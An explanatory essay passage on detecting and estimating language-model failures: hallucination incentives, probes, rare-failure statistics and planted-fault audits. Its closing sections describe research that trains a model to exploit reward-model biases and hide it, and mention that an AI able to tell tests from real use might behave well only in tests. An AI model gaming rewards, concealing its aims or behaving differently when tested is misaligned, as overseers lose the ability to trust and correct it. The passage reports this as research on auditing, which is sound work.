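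| Declines the 40 it hasn't learned | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If a test deducts *L* points for each error, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, that chance must be above 75%, but with no penalty any chance is enough. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use scores from such tests to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose the ones that guess.

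In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models from late 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, and the remainder is the share of questions the model declined.

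| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the falsehoods, but a developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject it for all four models. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in each test question. When they stated a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher under that penalty than they did without the instruction. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

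It is hard to tell whether this explanation has reduced falsehoods in practice. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini answers slightly fewer questions correctly, but it often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5. OpenAI released these newer models a month before the first paper appeared, so the paper did not cause the improvement. But three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and may have shared the idea there earlier.

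Models from spring 2026 still differed widely in how often they gave a false answer instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists results from the AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a false answer to 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 to 36%. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so about 37% of all its responses were false. Developers can evidently make models that guess less, but these figures don't show whether a change in scoring contributed.

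### How a familiar name releases an answer

The statistical argument explains why a model would invent a birthday, but not why it sometimes declines to. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for what distinguishes the two cases. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once.

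One feature was active almost only for known names, such as Michael Jordan, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". To test their effects, the researchers changed these features while the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question. The model declined far fewer than usual when the researchers altered its weights to prevent it from producing this feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

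Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the reason. Certain later parts of the network copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature makes these parts draw less on the name, and the known-name feature makes them draw more on it.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found a related mechanism in the same model. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

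They also examined a mistake the model made without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, although the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This suggests, as the statistical argument does not, that a model is more likely to state a falsehood when asked for a rare fact about a famous person than about an obscure one. The model has probably not learned a rare fact about an obscure person, but the unfamiliar name may make it decline to answer. A famous name prompts an answer whether or not the model has a good one. A user could therefore start by checking answers that give rare facts about famous people. Neither group measured how much more often these answers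 are false, but a tester could do so by asking the same obscure questions about famous and little-known people.

The account is incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features did not make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport, and many of the experiments needed changes far larger than the features' normal activity. A model can also be wrong about something familiar. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and that changing the features also affects this false answer.

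Knowing the mechanism does not make the errors easy to fix, either. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player, so strengthening it permanently would remove correct answers along with false ones.

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

People can also try to catch falsehoods without preventing them. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays were a warning in themselves. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of disagreement into a measurement. Their method asks a model the same question several times, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, and calculates

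*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of the probability that falls in each group. This number is the *semantic entropy*. With three different dates, each group has a share of one third, and *H* is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answers had been "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July", they would form a single group and *H* would be zero. Comparing words instead of meanings would count these as three different answers.

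Semantic entropy is an input-output method, so it works without an explanation of the error, but it requires generating several answers to each question and comparing them. Yarin Gal, the senior author, told the University of Oxford that this is a small burden where reliability matters. In the same announcement (University of Oxford, 2024), Farquhar acknowledged that the method misses consistent mistakes, which is a more serious limit. For example, if a model always attributed the same wrong paper to Karpathy, its answers would have a semantic entropy of zero.

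### Reading a warning from the model's activity

A probe can give a warning from a single answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had several models write long texts full of names, dates and references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked which of these it could confirm. The researchers used the labels to train probes that estimate, for each token, the chance that it belongs to something false:

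chance = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of numbers that represents the network's activity at one layer, **w** and *b* are constants learned from the labels, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This takes very little computing, and it happens while the model writes. For a stronger version, the researchers also adjusted the model's own weights slightly to make falsehoods easier to detect.

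The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. None of the probes' training examples came from the medical or mathematical tests.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
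| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The comparison on long texts is a little unfair, because Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for short answers and Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens did slightly better than the simple probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92). But the results on medicine and mathematics are impressive, especially since the mathematics problems contain no names or dates to check.

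The labels were imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Even the better probes caught only about 70% of the falsehoods in long texts at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the true items. In a text with 100 false items and 900 true ones, such a probe would flag about 70 false items and 90 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

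Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B whenever the probe's score passed a limit. Reducing falsehoods by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The two-answer check in Kalai's experiment eliminated between 8% and 27% of correct answers, but it ran on much stronger models, so the comparison is little evidence of which method is better.

A probe doesn't necessarily have to be inside the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues had one model read another's output, the reading model's probe usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC. The probe therefore seems to respond mostly to something in the text that a second model can also detect. Someone without access to a commercial model's internals could thus monitor it with a probe in a different model, which makes this an input-output method with respect to the commercial model.

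### A warning is not an explanation

A high score from a probe doesn't show whether the model never encountered a date, confused two people or repeated an error in its training text. These causes call for different remedies. The score also doesn't show how the model would answer if the question changed.

Ferrando and colleagues found a signal that is somewhat easier to interpret. In a small Gemma model, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about things that were still unknown, such as the cause of a fire under investigation. This suggests that the feature represents missing information in general, but it doesn't explain why a particular answer is wrong.

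In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a probe detects also causes the error. They trained probes to tell false answers from true ones in seven small, older models, then shifted each model's activity along the direction its probe used. They tried six strengths in both directions, and no false answer became correct. The probes may have found something that accompanies errors without causing them, or changing one layer at one moment may have been too crude. Such a shift also cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a birthday. In that case it could at most make the model decline to answer, as the unknown-name feature does, but Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as success.

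In the five larger models, the probability that the model gave to its own words was a better warning than the probe (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.67 for Qwen2.5 7B). Roy and colleagues trained on only 500 short trivia questions, while Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 labelled responses for their main probes, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Roy and colleagues see the probe's real advantage as its ability to give a warning before the model has written anything, though its AUC for Qwen2.5 7B at that point was only 0.63. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) describes a probe for the same task that is trained to predict how likely the model is to answer a question wrongly, rather than whether one particular answer was wrong.

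Developers can also use a detector to change the model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes a training method in which probes pick out doubtful claims and reward the model for correcting them. With this method, Google's Gemma 3 12B became 58% less likely to hallucinate. This training might teach a model to write falsehoods that the probe misses, but Goodfire reports that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. The method requires reliable warnings but no explanation of why each claim was false. A fact-checking program with web search could provide similar rewards without access to the model's internals, but looking up every claim would be much slower and more expensive than running a probe.

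## Failures too rare to find by testing

Language models state falsehoods often enough for a tester to count them. Other failures are so rare that a tester will probably never see one. They still matter when a single failure could kill people or when the system handles billions of cases. A long run of successful tests is weaker evidence against such failures than most people expect.

### The rule of three

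Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*),

which is 5% when *np* is 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. So *n* trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, only the conclusion that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A thousand clean trials rule out failure rates above 0.3%, and ruling out one failure in a million takes three million clean trials.

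The standard for airliners is much stricter. A fault that would bring the plane down should occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a fault, or about 340 years with a thousand copies of the system running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that testing cannot show that software fails this rarely. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that if all we know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, we should give it about an even chance of running for another *t* hours.

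*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Traffic in the United States causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test, because it would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none.

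The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the trials resemble the cases that arise in use, which raises the reference-class problem again.

### Evidence about how a system works

Engineers nevertheless build airliners that meet the standard, as far as anyone can tell. They do it by combining tests with knowledge of how the parts work together. Suppose a plane has two flight computers, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can check that rate with 300,000 hours of testing, which takes a hundred computers about four months. If the two computers fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours.

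The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two computers fail independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that stops both computers, such as the same mistake in both programs, the plane loses both about once in 100 million hours. That is a hundred times as often as the engineers calculated and ten times as often as the standard allows. On Ariane 5, the backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one and failed for the same reason. Having separate teams write the two programs helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can't confirm independence by testing, because they would have to count double failures,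 which are too rare to observe.

Knowledge of the design can also mislead testers. As Pratt said of the Pentium, nobody tests a table entry that the designers wrongly believe is unreachable.

### Proofs built from an explanation

For a neural network, researchers first have to work out what the parts do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for a very small transformer and turns the result into a mathematical guarantee. The network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. Its task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

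According to their explanation, the network first gives each number a weight, called attention, that is about 3.4 times the weight it would give a number one lower. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention. For 12, 40, 7 and 38, nearly all the attention goes to 40. By this explanation, errors should occur on inputs such as 40, 39, 39, 39, where the three copies of 39 together get almost as much attention as 40. They should also occur when all four numbers are about 6 or lower, because the copying step works less well for small numbers. Only about 0.01% of inputs are like this, so a tester who tried a thousand random inputs would probably not see one.

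There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of them. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and allows for the worst possible order. If the network gets these simple inputs right by a large enough margin, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that combine them. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with the simple pattern that the explanation describes, and assume that whatever is left over causes as much error as it could.

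| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace parts with simple patterns | 2 million | 61–70% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs. The shorter ones required more understanding of the network, and for proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation seemed to give a better guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations this way because one that leaves out something important gives a poor guarantee, however plausible it sounds.

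The result is much less impressive as a way to bound rare failures. The second proof in the table guarantees an error rate of at most 4.7%, while the network's actual rate is about 0.08%. A tester who ran a thousand random inputs and saw one error could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%, without any explanation. The proof gives certainty, but so does running every input, which is an input-output method. The explanation would become indispensable with longer inputs. With twenty numbers instead of four, there are about 10³⁶ inputs, which nobody could run. The computation needed for the second proof would grow only about 25-fold, though its guarantee might be worse.

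The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call noise, the part of the network's activity that the explanation doesn't cover. It is small in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where the noise in one part combines with the noise in the next in the most harmful way. One crude method of bounding the noise lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, although the networks were as accurate as before. Worst-case bounds on rounding error become useless for large networks in much the same way. Researchers have since extended the proof method to networks that do modular arithmetic, but according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), people have had to write these proofs by hand, which makes the method hard to apply to larger models.

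### Estimating the chance of a rare output

An estimate without a guarantee is easier to get. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to estimate how often a language model produces a particular token when that happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and gave them random strings of tokens of various kinds, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The methods they compared could use only 65,536 runs. If a token never appears in that many runs, the rule of three puts its probability below about 1 in 22,000, but every token in the test was already known to be rarer than that.

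Their most successful approach, *importance sampling*, looks for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having looked. If *p*(*x*) is the normal probability of an input *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability under the search, then

probability of the output = average of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the searched inputs, counting 0 whenever the output doesn't occur.

Suppose the output occurs only when the input ends in a certain token, which normally happens once in a million inputs. If the search puts that token at the end of half its inputs, the output occurs in half the runs, and each of those runs counts as two millionths of an occurrence. Averaging over all the runs gives the correct rate, one in a million, and a few dozen runs are enough to estimate it.

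One version of the search calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the score of the rare output, makes the helpful tokens more common, and repeats. Another changes one token at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the score, so it can also find tokens that work only in combination. The first version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

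Wu and Hilton's other approach can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding any input that causes it. It runs the model on random inputs and records its internal activity just before the final step. It splits each record into two parts, one that pushes towards the rare output and one that contains everything else, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs this makes about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of them in which the rare output has the highest score. The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but the method relies on the stronger assumption that they are independent. A simpler variant fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare output's score and the highest score.

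Both search methods beat the recombination method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was hardly better than giving the same guess for every token, which is about all that plain sampling can do here. The search methods use the weights as a guide, so they aren't strictly input-output methods, but they don't require anyone to know why an input causes the output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a flaw in this comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in real use. Without this adjustment, the searches often find no example of the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate, because very large values are more common in a model's activity than the independence assumption implies.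 Parulekar and Liu propose working towards the rare output in stages. Their program starts with many records of activity, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. If a tenth are kept at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. This method was more accurate than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer one. Someone who fears underestimates much more than overestimates may still prefer recombination.

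Searching for failures also cannot work for some systems. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but someone who knows what the program does can treat its output as random and calculate the probability of that hash.

### Estimates from the weights alone

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more ambitious goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on *N* random inputs and average the results, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, another method can always deduce the average from that structure at least as accurately in the same computing time. Such a method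 would not assume that untested inputs will resemble tested ones. ARC wants this because an AI system that could tell tests from real use might behave well in every test.

The article's example of the possible gain is a catastrophe that occurs only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. As with the flight computers, this estimate is valid only if the conditions are independent. If one input in a billion makes all three true, the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion.

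ARC has implemented the idea for untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, mainly used networks with 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, such a network has about 330,000 weights. The method never runs the network on an input.

1. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs, which are 256 independent random numbers that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
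2. When the network multiplies by weights and adds up, the method calculates the average of each sum and how the sums vary together.
3. When the network replaces negative values with zero, the method estimates how this changes those quantities. For a single unit whose values follow the standard bell curve, the new average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer and reports the average at the output.

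Each sum has many terms that vary almost independently, so its values roughly follow a bell curve. More accurate versions of the method also track how groups of three or four units depart from this pattern. For a given depth, sampling should need more computing than the best version, by a factor proportional to the number of units in a layer.

In the experiments, the best versions of the method used as much computation as sampling and had about a thousandth of its squared error in networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth in networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also tested rare events in networks with four hidden layers by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000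 with an error of less than 30%, whereas that many sample runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the method's running time is often longer than sampling's because nobody has optimized the program for speed. More importantly, the method doesn't yet work for trained networks. Training adjusts the weights so that particular groups of units act together, and the departures from a bell curve that the method ignores may be the ones that matter. ARC has partial results for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of structure that such a method could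 use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also running a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, to improve the estimates for random networks. One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), reports in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* a score 4.2 times better than random sampling. The entry runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, so at least part of what ARC hopes to gain from a network's structure can also be gained by choosing test inputs well.

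Even if ARC succeeds, a user would know how often a system fails, much more precisely than from tests, but still not why. ARC expects its explanations to be written in a formal language, to be perhaps as large as the network itself, and to be no easier for a person to understand than the weights. A program would take the explanation as input and return a failure rate.

### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

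Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare failures without looking inside the model. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that has produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. That chance differs enormously between queries, and in a large deployment most of the danger comes from the few riskiest. Jones and colleagues measure the chance for each query in a small test, look at how it rises among the riskiest queries, and extend the trend to estimate the risk in a large deployment.

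Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs, suggests the form of the trend. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level such that only one query in *n* has a higher chance of a harmful answer. For many distributions, −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises in a straight line with log *n* once *n* is large. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. The natural logarithm of the chance has halved, from −13.8 to −6.9. If the line continues, it will halve again with each further factor of ten, so one query in 10,000 will have at least a 3% chance and one in 100,000 at least an 18% chance. A test of 1,000 queries might easily have produced no harmful answers.

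To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested two Claude models from 2024, along with their versions from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts from a line through the riskiest queries were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the queries. The gap between the methods was larger when they forecast how many queries would exceed a given level of risk. The line was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the bell curve by at least 2,000.

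A factor of ten is a large error by engineering standards, but without the forecasts, a developer who has seen no failures would have only the rule of three. The forecasts also concern commercial language models, which no method based on internals has come close to handling.

### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Tried on | Rarest failures reached | Assumption about untested inputs |
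|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | Anything | About 3 in *n* after *n* clean trials | They resemble the tested ones |
| Compact proof | Trained network with 8,300 weights | At best a guarantee of 4.7% errors or fewer | None |
| Searching for inputs | Trained transformers with 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion, with many estimates of zero | The search finds the main causes of the failure |
| Recombining activity | The same transformers | 1 in a billion, often too high | Two parts of the activity vary independently |
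| Estimate from the weights | Untrained networks with 330,000 weights | About 1 in 570,000 | The relations between units that it ignores are weak |
| Forecast from risky queries | Commercial language models | The riskiest of 90,000 queries | Risk keeps rising along the same line |

The proof is the only method that assumes nothing about untested inputs, and its bound is by far the weakest. Forecasting is the most practical method, but it works only if some of the tested queries come close to failing. It would have suited the Patriot, whose range gate drifted further off target with every hour. The Pentium got any given division either right every time or wrong every time, so forecasting would have been useless there because the correct divisions included no near misses to extrapolate from. If a language model has a failure of that kind, set off by one unusual combination of words, a forecast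 based on ordinary queries will probably miss it.

The methods also differ in what a user has to do when conditions change. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in the test and in use come from the same population, and they note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt to it. A new population of queries requires a new test. In a compact proof or an estimate from the weights, the population is part of the calculation, so an analyst can change it and recalculate without collecting new cases. This advantage of knowing how the network works depends on having a mathematical description of the inputs. Such a description exists for random numbers and random strings of tokens, but not for what people will ask a language model next year. ARC accepts that someone will have to learn this from data.

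### The failure rate of a system that keeps changing

All of this assumes that the system stays the same during measurement. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask what a failure rate means when developers keep replacing the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. They argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact version in use.

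The definition of failure can change the failure rate considerably. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the task succeeds, and a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. A system that detects that it lacks the information and hands the case to a person has succeeded. A rate also needs a measure of use, such as miles driven, hours of work or calls to other programs, because a list of incidents alone shows what can go wrong but not how often.

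They treat every update as a repair, whose effect shows up as a change in the rate. Their example is a set of 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving cars from four companies left automatic mode on public roads in California. For each company, they fitted

expected events in month *t* = miles driven × e^(α + β*t*),

where a negative β means that the cars were improving. For Waymo, β was −0.021, or about 2% fewer events per mile each month. If the events were independent, its standard error would be 0.011, and the improvement would look fairly convincing. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. This raises the standard error to 0.016, and the trend could then easily be chance. For Cruise and Pony AI, the improvement remained clear after the same correction. The rule of three relies on independence too, so if failures come in clusters, a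 clean record is weaker evidence than 3/*n* suggests.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence anyone can collect. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would have to run the same software for twelve and a half years. An AI system that handles a million tasks a day produces evidence much faster. After two months without a failure, its developer could claim a failure rate below 1 in 20 million, if someone had checked every task. But the count of tasks without a failure starts again when the developer replaces the model.

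Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the parts a change affects. In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which parts use the changed code and rely on existing evidence for the rest. But retraining a neural network can alter every weight, and without an explanation of what the weights do, engineers can't tell which earlier test results still hold.

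## Finding a planted fault with and without access to the internals

Transluce's explanation of why a model judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 led to a successful repair, but a somewhat different explanation might have led to the same repair, and nobody could look up the correct one. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault. They train a model to err in a way they have chosen, give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and check the investigators' explanations against it. Adebayo and colleagues did this with tags on hand X-rays. Researchers can also use a planted fault to directly compare an investigator who has the model's weights with one who has only its answers.

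### One network, thousands of explanations

A false explanation can pass every test its author thought of. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, so activity in parts of the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

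Interpretability methods can produce similar results. In one of the paper's experiments, probes used the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and did much better than chance. Probes also worked on copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 such copies.

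Better statistics would not remove every ambiguity. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher removes *B*, sees that the output is still right, and concludes that the network works through *A*. Another removes *A* and concludes that it works through *B*. An engineer who believed the first researcher and disabled *A* to change the network's behaviour would see no change. The researchers can settle the matter by keeping the input at 0 and forcing each unit to 1 in turn. The output becomes 1 both times, so both units matter and neither researcher's account is right. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which units to force.

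Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that each perform this task perfectly on their own. Each part could be read as a combination of simple logical steps, such as AND and OR, in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. In other networks they trained, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the layers from two units to five.

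Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between explanations may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network. It hardly matters for this network, which has only four possible inputs, because every explanation gives the same outputs for them. It matters when explanations agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others, as the readings "doctor" and "male" do in the toy translation network that Lee and colleagues describe.

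### Predicting a planted rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a model's internals helps an investigator predict its decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. Each copy had its own rule based on one to four of the facts, such as answering yes for any red car with more than 200 horsepower.

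An AI investigator saw a model's answers in ten cases and proposed a rule, which a second AI applied to 90 new cases. Some investigators also saw an interpretability tool's output for the ten cases. The researchers had trained a third of the models to state their true rule as a reason, a third to state a false rule about other facts, and a third to give no reason. The table shows the percentage of new decisions that the investigators predicted correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

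| Available besides the ten cases | Models giving no reason | Models giving the true reason | Models giving a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance score for each fact | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

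Asking the model for its reason was the best method when the stated reason was the real one. Otherwise the relevance scores did best, improving predictions by about four or five points. Like saliency maps, these scores estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. Neither circuit tracing, the method Lindsey and colleagues used to study addition, nor the sparse autoencoder brought a reliable benefit.

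The last row of the table shows a method that uses only inputs and outputs. A simple program generated decision trees that fitted the ten cases and let them vote on each new one. It came within about three points of the relevance scores, but it had to be given the form of the rule, which an investigator of a real fault would not know. Seeing more cases also substituted for access to the internals. With only three cases, relevance scores gave a lead of about ten points when the model's reasons were absent or false, and the lead shrank as the number of cases grew. Anyone who can question a model can usually get more cases with little effort.

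The relevance scores were more useful for identifying which facts mattered. For models that gave no reason, investigators who had the scores reached 78, compared with 62 for those who had only the cases, on a scale where 100 means naming all the right facts and no wrong ones. The investigators with relevance scores still often got the thresholds wrong, so much of this advantage didn't carry over to their predictions.

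### Models trained to hide a habit

A rule about ten facts is much tidier than most real faults. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a broader fault. Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these biases systematically and to conceal that it was doing so.

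*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built a replica. Those researchers trained a model on invented documents about the biases and on examples of the behaviour, and then trained it not to disclose what it was doing. One such document might report a fictitious study which found that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong.

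*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model without knowing its secret, and three found it. This shows that a planted aim can be found even when the model conceals it. But with four teams and several kinds of evidence, we can't tell from the result how much any one kind contributed. The same people also can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer.

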